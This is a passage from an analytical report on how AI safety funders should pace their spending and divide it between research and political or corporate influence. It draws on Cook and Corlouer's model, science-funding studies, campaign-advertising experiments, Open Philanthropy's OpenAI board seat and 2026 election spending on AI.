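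Cook and Corlouer found a similar pattern in their full model. With ten times their base capital of $4 billion, the best plan was to spend at a much higher rate and go directly to the steep part of the curve. With a tenth of the base capital, the best plan was to save and reach the steep part later. A funder who would stay on the flat early part whatever they did should spend more steadily. These results depend on how much research and influence already exist, because that determines how much more is needed to reach the steep part.

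They also reported how starting capital affects the chance of success, averaged over possible arrival dates and discounted at 2% a year. The value is 0.092 with a tenth of the base capital, 0.317 with the base amount and 0.668 with ten times as much. With a thousandth of the base capital it is still 0.031, because past work also contributes to success.

Extra money has diminishing returns in these results, despite the S-shaped curve. Each additional billion dollars adds about 0.08 to the value between $400 million and $2 billion of capital, 0.05 between $2 billion and $4 billion, and less than 0.01 between $6 billion and $40 billion. This is probably because the returns exponents are low, so a tenfold increase in spending only about doubles the speed of research. Small funders may have reason to wait, but these figures give them no reason to think their money is too little to matter.

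### Evidence from other sciences

Cook and Corlouer guessed the research exponent, but suggested estimating it from citations or from votes on posts in the Alignment Forum (a website for technical safety research). The closest measurements come from academic science.

In a preliminary paper, *Publication Outcome of Public Funding in Science*, Mairesse, Pezzoni and colleagues (2018) studied 240 lead researchers and 1,544 grants at a small, highly selective American university. They matched papers to grants by looking for papers that a researcher had written with the doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers each grant supported. They estimated that 10% more funding for a researcher leads to about 3.3% more papers and lowers the average impact factor of the journals they appear in (a measure of how often other papers cite a journal) by about 1.1%.

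In this report's terms, the exponent is 0.33 if the funder counts papers and about 0.22 if the funder weights them by impact factor. Doubling a researcher's money would then yield 26% more output by the first measure and 16% more by the second. Both figures are close to Cook and Corlouer's guess, but researchers at an elite university may not resemble those in a young field.

Mairesse and colleagues cite a different estimate, an exponent of 0.6 among applicants to an Italian biotechnology programme. They also cite a finding that winning a research grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) raised a scientist's publications by only 7% over five years. The NIH finding doesn't give an exponent, because it compares scientists who won a grant with those who didn't, regardless of the amount.

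Diminishing returns may also affect whole institutions. Marginal Revolution's *Is NIH funding seeing diminishing returns?* (2018) reprints the abstract of a study of institutions that received between $3 million and $440 million a year from the NIH. Better-funded institutions were less productive, as measured by publications and citations. But this is a correlation, and they may do different kinds of work. The National Science Foundation reports that spending per publication at American universities rose from the late 1980s to 2006 and then levelled off, but cautions that the rise doesn't necessarily indicate diminishing returns.

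Small organisations may even see increasing returns. AI Impacts' *Returns to scale in research* describes research organisations becoming more efficient as they grow, up to some size, and less efficient beyond it. A single exponent below 1 can't represent this pattern. If a funder pays for a three-person group to grow to ten, the second half of the money could therefore achieve more than the first.

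The estimates for individual researchers also leave out the option of bringing new people into the field. Returns might then diminish more slowly, since a new researcher adds working hours that no grant to an existing one can buy. But established scientists may be expensive to attract. Kyle Myers, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), used NIH data to estimate that getting a scientist to change direction even modestly required four times the funding, or about $1 million more a year. Students who have not yet chosen a specialty may cost much less to attract.

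Returns also depend heavily on whom the funder chooses. In *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025) surveyed professors at about 150 American institutions and inferred their beliefs about their own productivity from how much salary they would give up for research funding or free time. By this measure, a researcher at the 90th percentile of a broad field was about 52 times as productive as one at the 10th. Bertolotti and colleagues estimated that allocating the same resources better could raise total output by 160%. They regard these figures as upper bounds because they come from hypothetical choices. Their model assumes that each researcher's returns don't diminish, so it provides no evidence about η. But the results suggest that a funder who spends too quickly to choose well could lose a great deal.

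All this evidence is about published research, which is an imperfect measure of safety. One good method might be enough to control the most dangerous AI systems, but a hundred papers might also make them no easier to control. None of the evidence measures influence, and the S-shaped curve is still an assumption.

### How fast funders can give money away

Before money can produce research, someone has to find and choose a project to fund. In 2022, Cook and Corlouer thought funders were short of both evaluators and projects that could use large sums. They expected returns to diminish less steeply once grantmakers had built more capacity, but their model keeps the exponents that set this steepness constant.

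By 2026 people were complaining publicly about the shortage of evaluators. Luke Muehlhauser's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) is a recruiting appeal from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which expected to direct about $1 billion from its main funder to AI work that year. Muehlhauser wrote that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year, and that an unfilled post usually delays the money by another year. Starting new organisations takes the most staff time, because a grantmaker has to identify a gap and then find somebody to fill it, and suitable founders are also scarce.

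Readers disputed how serious the shortage of grantmakers was. One named five organisations that he thought could use another $10 million, and asked why they still lacked money if the only problem was too few people to approve grants. Muehlhauser answered that some organisations want other funders, that some could use more money only on projects below Coefficient Giving's standard, and that others were waiting for a review. Only the last reason is a shortage of grantmakers. The second is diminishing returns, which hiring more evaluators would not remove.

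Coefficient Giving is also making larger grants after shorter investigations, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. These include $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. That grant is larger than the $132 million total that Cook and Corlouer counted for Open Philanthropy's AI safety research grants from 2015 to 2022. Coefficient Giving also encourages grantees to spend more on salaries and on computing power, which lets the same researchers run more experiments. Higher salaries may attract people from AI companies, but when they go to people who would have done the work anyway, they only raise its price.

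If capacity takes years to build, a funder can't save everything for one burst of spending near the end. Suppose the field can grow by 50% a year without wasting much money. To spend $1 billion a year well three years from now, funders would need to spend about $300 million this year, and some of that should go towards finding the grantmakers and founders who will handle the rest.

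## How far research and influence can replace each other

Funders have to divide their money between research and influence, however quickly they spend it. If more of one makes up for less of the other, they can buy whichever is cheaper. If it doesn't, the scarcer of the two limits the chance of success, and more of the other won't help much.

### What each does without the other

Developers can leave useful safety methods unused for years. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), an essay by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, gives the example of constitutional classifiers, filters trained to block dangerous requests and answers. More than a year after the paper describing them came out, nobody had released a ready-to-install version for other companies. The essay also cites SaferAI's ratings of how AI companies manage risk. The best company scored 35%, while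 a company that adopted every good practice found at any of its rivals would score 59%. Closing that gap takes influence rather than new ideas. Getting from 59% to 100% would require practices that no rated company follows, some of which may not have been invented yet.

People can also have influence over AI without the research they need to use it well. In 2026 the European Union postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, to December 2027 for standalone systems and to August 2028 for those built into other products. *AI Alignment Is a Governance Problem*, a post on a personal website, attributes the delay to a lack of designated enforcement authorities, missing technical standards for companies to follow, and industry lobbying. Only the missing standards reflect a shortage of technical work, but without them the law had little to require. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a 2026 survey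 of people who work in national security, quotes a respondent who thought policymakers depended on industry and had "no independent capacity for evaluation".

Some grants add to both research and influence. A safety team inside an AI company develops methods and can get them adopted, because its members work alongside the people who train the models. Published research can also earn influence. In every presentation to policymakers, the head of CeSIA now shows the same paper, which demonstrates that leading AI models could be dangerously misaligned. Substitutability matters less for these grants because the funder doesn't have to choose between research and influence.

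A policy that delays deployment is harder to classify, but it counts as influence under Cook and Corlouer's definition of research. That definition assumes complete control of the system, except for the power to delay deployment indefinitely. Without this exception, no research would ever be necessary, because a funder with complete control could choose never to deploy the system.

A permanent ban would replace safety research, but a temporary delay helps mainly if somebody uses the time to do that research. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) models the timing of superintelligence, allowing for progress in safety. Under many of the sets of assumptions he considers, the best course is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully, although he warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. In Cook and Corlouer's model, influence does not affect when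 AI arrives. They expect that including delay would shift spending towards influence, but they doubt that funders can delay an early arrival by enough to change the results much.

### The preparedness formula

To calculate preparedness, S, from the two stocks, Cook and Corlouer use a formula that economists apply to inputs such as labour and machinery:

S = (γR^ρ + (1 − γ)I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

R is the research stock and I is the influence stock. The share parameter, γ, lies between 0 and 1 and sets the relative importance of research. Substitutability, ρ, can be any number up to 1. When ρ is 1, preparedness is a weighted average of the two stocks, so a unit of research always replaces the same amount of influence. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, preparedness approaches the smaller of the two.

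Economists usually express substitutability as the elasticity of substitution, which is 1/(1 − ρ). Here it is the percentage by which a funder should raise the ratio of research to influence when influence becomes 1% more expensive relative to research, in order to reach a given level of preparedness at the lowest cost. At a ρ of 0.3 the elasticity is 1.43, so if the relative price of influence doubles, the funder should buy 2.7 times as much research for each unit of influence. At a ρ of −10 the elasticity is 0.09, and the same doubling should raise the ratio by only 6.5%.

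The units are somewhat arbitrary. Cook and Corlouer count the effort people have put in, adjusted for quality and excluding work that is no longer relevant. Because γ depends on the units, it can't be derived from first principles, and they settled on 0.6. Measuring influence in different units would change γ but not ρ.

Suppose that R is 100, I is 10 and γ is 0.5. Preparedness then depends heavily on ρ:

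| ρ | Preparedness | Gain from 10 more units of research | Gain from 10 more units of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 38 | 2.5 | 10.8 |
| near 0 | 32 | 1.5 | 13.1 |
| −10 | 11 | almost 0 | 10.7 |

At a ρ of −10, the first 10 units of research raise preparedness nearly as much as all 100 do, because too little influence limits preparedness. At a ρ of 0.3, a safety team that added 5 units each of research and influence would raise preparedness by about 7. That is less than 10 units of influence would add, but nearly three times as much as 10 units of research would.

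For very small additions, differentiating the formula gives the value of a unit of influence relative to a unit of research:

[(1 − γ)/γ] × (R/I)^(1 − ρ)

When γ is 0.5, the first factor is 1, so the ratio depends only on how scarce influence is and how well research can replace it. The ratio is 1 when ρ is 1, about 5 when ρ is 0.3, and near 10 when ρ is near zero. If γ is 0.6 instead, research matters more, and the ratio at a ρ of 0.3 falls to about 3.3.

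Cook and Corlouer chose a ρ of 0.3 because they thought the problem was mainly technical, but that in practice nobody could solve it without influencing AI developers. That reason fits the value poorly, because at any ρ above zero, enough research can produce any level of preparedness without influence. In the example, a funder who lost all 10 units of influence could restore preparedness to 38 by increasing research from 100 units to about 390. If ρ is zero or lower, having no influence reduces preparedness to zero, however much research there is. A funder who believes that success is impossible without influence should therefore choose a ρ no higher than zero, while 0.3 suits one who thinks it is possible but very expensive.

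### What substitutability does to timing

When influence is scarce and research is a poor replacement for it, the most obvious effect is that the funder should spend a larger share of the money on influence. Suppose, in the example above, that both stocks cost the same to build, neither fades, and the returns exponent is 0.3 for each. A funder making small additions should then split spending equally if ρ is 1, but spend ten times as much on influence as on research if ρ is 0.3.

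Scarcity also affects how fast to spend, because the first additions to a scarce stock are worth the most. In the previous section, a funder dividing money between this year and next did best to spend 58% of it this year when the exponent was 0.3. That assumed every unit was worth the same. Suppose instead that a unit of influence is worth twice as much if AI arrives before the second payment, when influence is scarcer, as it is if AI arrives after both payments. The best share to spend this year then rises to 64%.

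Rising prices strengthen the case for spending early. If influence becomes more expensive, the funder can switch to research when ρ is high, but will still have to buy influence at the higher price when ρ is low. Buying some influence before its price rises is therefore more attractive when ρ is low.

Cook and Corlouer ran their full model with ρ set to −10, 0.001, 0.3 and 1, keeping the other inputs the same. They used 0.001 instead of 0 because the formula divides by ρ. Under their inputs, the funder had much more research than influence, even after weighting by importance. With ρ at −10, the best plan was to spend at a high rate to acquire influence. With ρ at 1, nearly all the money went to research, which was cheaper in their model because it faded more slowly and its returns diminished less steeply. Some money still went to influence because, when research spending is very high, the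 first few dollars spent on influence are better value than more research.

In the standard case, where ρ is 0.3, research and influence each received roughly half the money. This split is much more even than in the simple example, presumably because influence in the full model fades and grows more expensive.

Low substitutability can justify spending quickly even when transformative AI is probably far off. Cook and Corlouer found such a case with a median arrival date of 2050 and ρ close to zero, where the funder did best by spending heavily at first, in effect betting on an early arrival. They say this can happen when influence fades quickly or soon becomes expensive, since research can't compensate for either. They also found an opposite case, with a median of 2030 and ρ at 0.8, where the funder did best by saving for a late arrival. That case applies to fewer funders because it required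 a low discount rate and a current chance of success of only 0.1%.

The formula treats the stocks of research and influence alike, so if research is scarcer and ρ is low, the funder should buy research quickly. Speed matters even more if some of the research has to be done in sequence, as in Soares's toy model, because spending more later can't make up for a late start.

### Whether research or influence is the bottleneck

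People in the field rarely discuss ρ. They argue about whether technical work or governance is the bottleneck, which makes sense only if ρ is fairly low. If research and influence were near-perfect substitutes, neither could be a bottleneck, because more of one could make up for a shortage of the other. So the two sides mostly disagree about which stock is scarcer.

The CeSIA essay argues for influence. It quotes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who five years earlier had thought that the problem needed fundamental insights. He now thinks a list of about 40 fairly easy measures would remove much of the risk, but that AI companies have less time for them and are less willing to adopt them than he had expected. If he is right, research has become less scarce relative to influence, and additional influence has become more valuable.

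Readers of the essay questioned whether existing methods are good enough. One recalled that Shlegeris's list was meant for AI of roughly human ability, not for systems far beyond it. Another worried about AI that keeps learning after its release, and the essay's author agreed that this would probably make many current tests useless. The author replied that people would find out when today's methods stop working by adopting them, and that companies won't provide the necessary evidence unless a law requires it. On this view, spending on influence also produces knowledge.

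The essay also reports estimates by Ryan Greenblatt, another Redwood researcher, of how much political will could reduce the risk of an AI takeover. He put the risk at about 45% in a world like today's, where perhaps ten people in each company are trying to implement safety measures, and at about 7% under a strong international agreement with real enforcement and a slowdown. He later said he expected a significantly smaller reduction, and the author replied with an updated figure of about 19%, which is still less than half of 45%. But the slowdown helps partly by giving researchers more time, so the estimates don't show that influence could succeed without research.

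*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, from February 2026, also points towards influence. It asked people attending a meeting on existential risk to choose up to three of 14 areas that most needed significantly more resources. They most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, and corporate advocacy. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which came tenth. One critic objected that the organisers had selected people with similar views, and guessed that this group represented about 30% of thinking in the field. The CeSIA essay has a similar weakness, because its author runs an organisation that does the work the essay recommends. The author tells readers to discount the argument accordingly.

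Others emphasise research. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) calls for urgent work on making AI reliable and secure, and says that uncertainty about which technical directions to pursue is one of the things holding back progress. More influence over AI companies wouldn't remove that uncertainty. *A layman-friendly summary of alignment research*, the public version of a note written for French officials, says that existing safety methods are not satisfactory for AGI or anything more capable.

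These positions are compatible if they concern different systems. For AI that exists now or will soon, companies haven't adopted some known safety measures, so influence is probably scarcer than research. For AI far more capable than people, nobody knows which measures would be enough, so research may be scarcer. A funder therefore needs to decide which systems a grant is meant to make safe before deciding whether research or influence is scarcer.

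There are also arguments that ρ is high, so that neither stock need be a bottleneck. Research can reduce the need for influence by developing safety measures that take little money or effort to adopt. Many developers would probably adopt such measures without being pressed. The CeSIA essay itself recommends a shared library of safety methods that any developer could install with little effort. But even measures that are easy to adopt can go unused for a long time. Screening orders for synthetic DNA would make it harder to build a biological weapon, and the US government's AI Action Plan mentioned it, but according to the essay no law yet required it.

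Influence can also replace some of the funder's research. A government that takes the risk seriously could make companies do the research at their own expense, or forbid dangerous systems until the companies have done it. Somebody still has to do the research in either case, so this argument bears more on who should pay for it than on whether preparedness needs it.

Technical researchers don't generally seem to think their work is enough by itself. In a reply to the 2025 essay *Reframing AI safety as a neverending institutional challenge*, one of them denied that the field sees technical work as sufficient. He wrote that practically every technical alignment researcher he could think of also talked about governance and competition between developers. If research and influence are both necessary, ρ is zero or lower.

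### Choosing a value for ρ

Nobody has measured ρ. In manufacturing, economists can estimate substitutability from how output changes when firms use more machines and fewer workers. Nobody can observe preparedness in the same way, because the result appears only when transformative AI arrives, which will probably happen only once. Cook and Corlouer gave 90% confidence intervals for most of their inputs but none for ρ.

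Opinions about the bottleneck don't reveal ρ either. Suppose experts agree that a unit of influence is worth five units of research. This could be because ρ is 0.3 and there is ten times as much research as influence, or because ρ is 1 and γ is one sixth, so that influence matters more regardless of the amounts. The difference appears only as the funder buys more influence. Research eventually becomes the better purchase if ρ is 0.3, but a unit of influence is still worth five units of research if ρ is 1.

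The best available evidence is probably how opinions change as one stock grows. Shlegeris used to think insights were needed and now thinks companies need to act, which is the shift we would expect as research accumulates if ρ is below 1. But he is one person, and he may instead have concluded that the problem was easier than he had thought. The unused safety methods and the law without standards are also easier to explain if ρ is around zero or below than if it is close to 1, though none of this evidence is precise enough to distinguish a ρ of 0.3 from one of −1.

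A funder may not need that much precision. With ten times as much research as influence and a γ of 0.5, a unit of influence is worth at least five units of research if ρ is 0.3 or lower. The funder should then buy influence first unless it costs more than five times as much as research, after allowing for how quickly influence fades. At a ρ of 0.8, a unit of influence is worth only 1.6 units of research, so a modest difference in price or durability could reverse the choice.

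## Influence that fades and grows more expensive

"Losing influence" can mean that the influence a funder already holds fades, as when a friendly official retires, or that new influence becomes more expensive, as when more lobbyists compete for an official's attention. Fading is often a reason to buy influence late, so that it has little time to fade before transformative AI arrives, while rising prices are a reason to buy it early.

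A small extension of the base case keeps the two apart. The depreciation rate, λ, is the yearly rate at which the existing stock of influence fades. Price growth, κ, is the yearly rate at which a given budget's yield of new influence falls. If the funder spends x a year, the stock changes by

dI/dt = e^(−κt) × x^η − λI

The first term is the influence the funder adds, and the second is the influence that fades. Cook and Corlouer use a similar equation, but their yield falls along an S-shaped curve, and existing influence makes new influence cheaper. The calculations below are illustrations, and only the rule for a known deadline has a close published counterpart.

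### When the funder knows the deadline

Suppose transformative AI will certainly arrive at time T. A unit of influence that the funder buys at time s then has T − s years in which to fade, and e^(−λ(T−s)) of it is left on arrival. As in the base case, the best schedule makes a dollar do equally much good at every date. Ignoring price growth, that means

e^(rs) × η x(s)^(η−1) × e^(−λ(T−s)) = constant

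so spending should grow at a yearly rate of

g = (r + λ)/(1 − η)

With a 5% return, a λ of 0.25 and an η of 0.2, spending grows at a continuous rate of 37.5%, which makes each year's budget about 45% larger than the last. If the deadline is ten years away, 54% of the spending falls in the last two years and only 3% in the first two. For research with a λ of 0.03 and an η of 0.3, the rate is only 11%, and 30% of the spending falls in the last two years.

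*Electoral Campaigns as Dynamic Contests* (Acharya, Grillo and colleagues, 2024) derives almost the same rule for election campaigns, which also have a known deadline. In its model, two candidates with fixed budgets compete for popularity, and only a share δ of a lead survives from one week to the next. Both candidates should multiply their spending by δ^(1/(β−1)) every week, which is the formula above with no interest and with β in place of η. They should spread their spending out because returns diminish, but spend more in later weeks because leads decay. The rival doesn't change the schedule, because both candidates should spend the same share of their remaining money each week.

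The idea of influence as a stock that wears out comes from advertising. In 1962 Marc Nerlove and Kenneth Arrow modelled a firm that buys customer "goodwill", which then depreciates. Artzrouni and Cassagnard studied a version with a fixed end date and found that the firm should let its goodwill run down as the end approaches. Goodwill earns the firm profits every year, so goodwill bought near the end has little time to earn any. A funder who knows when transformative AI will arrive should instead build up influence as the date approaches, because that influence is useful only when transformative AI arrives.

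### When the deadline is unknown

If the date is unknown and the hazard is constant at h, fading has no effect on timing at all. Assume, as in the base case, that the benefit is proportional to the stock on arrival. The expected value of a unit of influence that the funder buys at time s is then

∫ h e^(−(h+d)t) × e^(−λ(t−s)) dt, from t = s to ∞, = [h/(h + d + λ)] × e^(−(h+d)s)

The depreciation rate appears only in the fraction, which is the same for every s. With a constant hazard, a funder who has waited five years faces the same expected wait for AI as at the start. Influence they buy then will fade as much before AI arrives as influence they buy today.

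Fading still makes influence less valuable. With a median arrival date six years away and a discount rate of 1%, the fraction is 0.31 if λ is 0.25 and 0.74 if λ is 0.03. This gives the funder a reason to buy less influence and more research, but not to change the timing of either.

Price growth does affect timing. It multiplies the value of influence bought at time s by e^(−κs), so κ joins h and d in the formulas:

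g = (r − h − d − κ)/(1 − η)

x(0)/M = (h + d + κ − ηr)/(1 − η)

A percentage point of price growth therefore has the same effect as a percentage point on the discount rate. For a funder who buys only influence, with a 7% return and an η of 0.2, price growth of 8% a year raises the best spending rate by 10 percentage points. The rate rises from 14% to 24% if the median arrival date for transformative AI is six years away, and from 3% to 13% if it is 24 years away, so price growth can be a reason to spend faster even for a funder with long timelines.

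κ is lower than the rate at which project costs rise, because a funder who can pay for fewer projects drops the least useful ones. If the cost of every project doubled, a given budget would pay for half as many projects, but at an η of 0.2 it would still buy 87% as much influence. With the same η, the cost of every project would have to rise by almost 50% a year for κ to reach 8%.

### When some years are likelier than others

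Real forecasts don't have a constant hazard, so the depreciation rate usually matters. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of arriving in year 2, a 60% chance of arriving in year 8, and a 20% chance of never arriving. The funder can buy one unit of influence either now or in year 6.

With a λ of 0.25, waiting is clearly better. About 61% of a unit remains after two years and 14% after eight, so a unit the funder buys now is worth 0.2 × 0.61 + 0.6 × 0.14, or about 0.20. A unit they buy in year 6 is useless if AI arrives in year 2, but it has only two years to fade before year 8, so it is worth 0.6 × 0.61, or about 0.36.

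For research with a λ of 0.03, the values are 0.66 now and 0.57 in year 6, so the funder should buy it now. The table gives the same calculation for other depreciation rates. The last column shows how much the price can rise by year 6 before buying now becomes better.

| Depreciation rate (λ) | Half-life | Value if bought now | Value if bought in year 6 | Break-even price in year 6, relative to today |
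|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 23 years | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.9 |
| 0.15 | 4.6 years | 0.33 | 0.44 | 1.4 |
| 0.25 | 2.8 years | 0.20 | 0.36 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 8 months | 0.03 | 0.08 | 3.0 |

If influence costs three times as much by year 6, a funder with a λ of 0.25 should buy now, because buying later yields only 0.12 per unit of today's price. The break-even multiple can never exceed three, because even when influence fades so rapidly that buying now helps only if AI arrives in year 2, arrival in year 8 is just three times as likely.

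These figures leave out interest. At a 7% return, money grows by half in six years, so the break-even multiple for a λ of 0.25 rises from 1.8 to 2.7. If the price triples, buying now is still better, but only slightly.

### Does fast fading favour a bet on early arrival?

In the example, faster fading strengthens the case for waiting, whereas Cook and Corlouer claim that fast-fading influence can justify heavy early spending when research is a poor substitute for influence. The results may differ because the hazard in the example rises from 20% in year 2 to 75% in year 8.

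When the hazard falls, the result reverses. The funder from the section on discount rates gives even odds to a hazard of 30% a year and one of 3% a year. Ignoring interest and other catastrophes, planning to buy a unit of research with a λ of 0.03 in five years is worth 45% as much to this funder as buying it today. For a unit of influence with a λ of 0.25, the figure is 33%. Influence does most of its good in the world where AI arrives soon. If AI hasn't arrived after five years, the funder is probably in the world where it is far off, and most of the influence they buy then will fade before it arrives.

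Fading influence is therefore more urgent if the hazard falls over time, as in the Metaculus forecast for general AI, and less urgent if it rises, as in the expert panel's forecast.

Fading can favour an early bet for another reason, which applies only if the benefit isn't proportional to the stock. Suppose success requires 10 units when transformative AI arrives, and the funder starts with none. If the stock is research with a λ of 0.03, buying about 13 units now is enough for arrival in either year 2 or year 8. If it is influence with a λ of 0.25, the funder has to buy 16.5 units now to have 10 left in year 2. Fewer than 4 remain by year 6, and the funder has to buy another 13 then to have 10 in year 8. Because influence fades faster, preparing for both dates takes more than twice as many units as it does with research.

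A funder who can afford only one of the two influence purchases has to choose which arrival date to prepare for. With a 60% chance of arrival in year 8, the later date is the better choice unless the price rises steeply. But suppose the 60% is spread evenly over years 8 to 27, at 3% a year. A purchase of 16.5 units keeps the stock above 10 for only two years, so it covers at most a 6% chance of arrival, while buying now covers the 20% chance of arrival in year 2. Late arrival is also much harder to prepare for when its date is this uncertain, because the funder would have to replace 2.5 units every year to hold the stock at 10.

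This is probably part of what happens in Cook and Corlouer's model. They used a forecast with a 50% chance that transformative AI arrives by 2050 and a 75% chance that it arrives by 2075. If they measured the wait from 2022, the distribution they fitted to those numbers peaks around 2033 and has a long tail. A funder with this forecast can't maintain influence throughout the tail, so it may do better to concentrate on the years around the peak.

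Cook and Corlouer also assume that doubling the stock of influence makes new spending 23% more productive, because people who trust the funder are easier to persuade and may offer opportunities that others don't get. A funder who lets influence fade loses this advantage too. They admit the effect could reverse if people become suspicious of a group that is gathering power.

Fading influence therefore supports their claim only if the hazard is also falling or the probability of late arrival is spread too thinly to prepare for. Rapid price growth, the alternative condition they give, is a more dependable reason to buy influence early.

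### How long influence and research last

Cook and Corlouer guessed that λ is 0.25 for influence, which gives a half-life of 2.8 years. They reasoned that the companies a funder influences may become less important, and that new companies and researchers dilute the funder's share. Their 90% interval for λ runs from 0.15 to 3, so the half-life could be nearly five years or less than three months.

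The effect of political advertising, the best-measured kind of influence, fades much faster than that. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment during the 2006 campaign for governor of Texas. Incumbent Rick Perry's campaign spent about $2 million on television and radio advertisements, and the researchers randomly assigned when the television advertisements started in each media market and how many ran. According to a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, Perry's standing with voters was 4.73 percentage points higher in weeks when the advertisements ran. A week later the effect had vanished. The advertisements were cheap, at less than $5 per vote, but only for a candidate who bought them just before an election.

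*Electoral Campaigns as Dynamic Contests* estimates the decay in this experiment at 88% a week, compared with Cook and Corlouer's guess of about 0.5% a week. It also cites a survey-based study that estimated a decay of 52% a day, but the margin of error runs from no decay to complete decay.

Candidates behave as if their advertising lasts longer. Acharya and colleagues examined television spending in 601 American elections between 2000 and 2014. The median candidate raised spending by 16% a week, and working backwards through the formula gives weekly decay rates mostly below 25%. Candidates may be spending too early, or the experiments may overstate the decay. The estimate also depends on the method. In an earlier version of the paper, *Dynamic Campaign Spending* (2019), the researchers inferred weekly decay rates "well above 50%".

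Other kinds of persuasion last longer. In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) randomly assigned people to read one of five opinion pieces or none. The pieces moved readers' views on the issue by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and the effect lasted at least a month. A reasoned argument may have a longer effect than a thirty-second advertisement, though a month is short compared with 2.8 years.

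None of these studies covers the influence that AI funders mostly buy, such as relationships with officials, trained staff in government, or new laws. These probably last for years, and a law can stay in force after the campaign for it ends. But the evidence suggests that a single λ for all influence is too crude. A funder would do better to buy the lasting kinds early and save advertising money until a vote or decision is close.

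For research, Cook and Corlouer chose a λ of 0.03, or a half-life of 23 years. They guessed that between 1% and 30% of 2022's research on large language models would still be useful if AGI didn't come until 2050. They converted this to a yearly rate by dividing by 38 years, but 2022 to 2050 is only 28 years, which gives a λ between 0.04 and 0.16. Their 0.03 is below that range, which makes sense only if much of the field's research isn't about language models and will stay useful for longer.

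In the example with arrival in year 2 or year 8, ignoring interest, the funder should buy research now if λ is below about 0.07 and wait if it is higher. Economists who measure companies' research and development have traditionally assumed a depreciation rate of about 15% a year, which would favour waiting. But a company's research loses value partly because competitors copy it, whereas a safety method doesn't become less useful when other developers adopt it. The rate for safety research is therefore probably lower than 15%, though perhaps not as low as 3%.

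### The seat on OpenAI's board

The best-known purchase of influence over an AI developer is Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI, then a small non-profit. The grant was for $10 million a year for three years (Open Philanthropy, *OpenAI general support*, 2017). As part of the partnership, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversaw its safety and governance work. A little over two years after its founding, OpenAI listed him as one of its four directors.

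Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI rather than from the work the money would pay for. One of its reasons depended on transformative AI arriving early. It thought that if this happened within 20 years, OpenAI was fairly likely to be extraordinarily important, with far more influence than organisations that only worked on reducing risk. It added that planning more than ten years ahead is hard, and that a close relationship would help it respond to whatever happened.

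The price was controversial. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) wrote that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He suspected that OpenAI wanted the approval of a funder concerned about safety more than the money.

In hindsight the seat looks cheap. Two years after the grant, OpenAI set up a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft, and it seems very unlikely that $30 million would have bought a quarter of the board after that. In 2022 Cook and Corlouer guessed that investing in AI companies to influence their decisions might cost on the order of $100 million a year, ten times the yearly cost of the grant. Taken at face value, the two figures imply that the price rose by about 58% a year, but this compares an actual grant with a rough guess.

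It is harder to judge how long the influence lasted. Open Philanthropy planned to ask at the end of the grant whether OpenAI was still one of the few leading research groups, and it was. Open Philanthropy had thought that only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly met its criteria, but that a third company, Vicarious, possibly did too. Vicarious never became a leading developer, so a seat on its board would have lost most of its value.

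The seat lasted about four years, until Karnofsky left in 2021. By Cook and Corlouer's guess, 37% of the original influence would have remained by then. Even a seat that a funder still holds can give less influence than it appears to. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within days and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left.

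Personal relationships may have lasted longer than the seat. Dario Amodei, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers in 2017, was then a researcher at OpenAI. He later co-founded its competitor Anthropic, which he now runs. His departure shows how one event can affect both λ and κ. A strong new competitor made influence over OpenAI alone less valuable, and anyone who wanted influence over the leading companies now had to persuade one more company.

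### What political influence over AI costs

Cook and Corlouer guessed that a given amount of spending bought 60% as much influence in 2022 as in 2015. Their figure for 2017 was 90%, which implies that the price rose about 8% a year from 2017 to 2022. In their model the figure eventually falls to 2%, which they describe as influence becoming 50 times more expensive. Because of diminishing returns, the money a funder needs to gain the same influence rises far more than that. With an η of 0.2 and the same existing stock, a funder would need about 13 times as much money in 2022 to gain the influence that a given budget bought in 2015. At the 2% floor, the funder would need roughly 300 million times as much, so the model effectively assumes that funders will eventually be unable to buy influence.

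Spending on American politics in 2026 gives some evidence about the price of political influence. According to Sledge (2026), *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, the first large political fund devoted to AI, Leading the Future, started only in August 2025. It favours light regulation, and its donors include OpenAI's president and some of the company's investors. Public First, a rival network that supports stricter rules, followed within months. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent more than $63 million on the midterm elections, including the primaries, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million.

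The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York. Public First spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI safety law, and Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. Bores lost by 39% to 35%, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. Two years earlier, a funder backing such a candidate would have faced no large fund dedicated to opposing AI regulation. The price of this kind of influence therefore seems to have jumped within a year, which a constant κ can't represent.

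Lobbying costs have risen more gradually. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports that this was 61% more than a year earlier and a record for each company. The companies' own filings add up to $5.8 million because they use different accounting methods.

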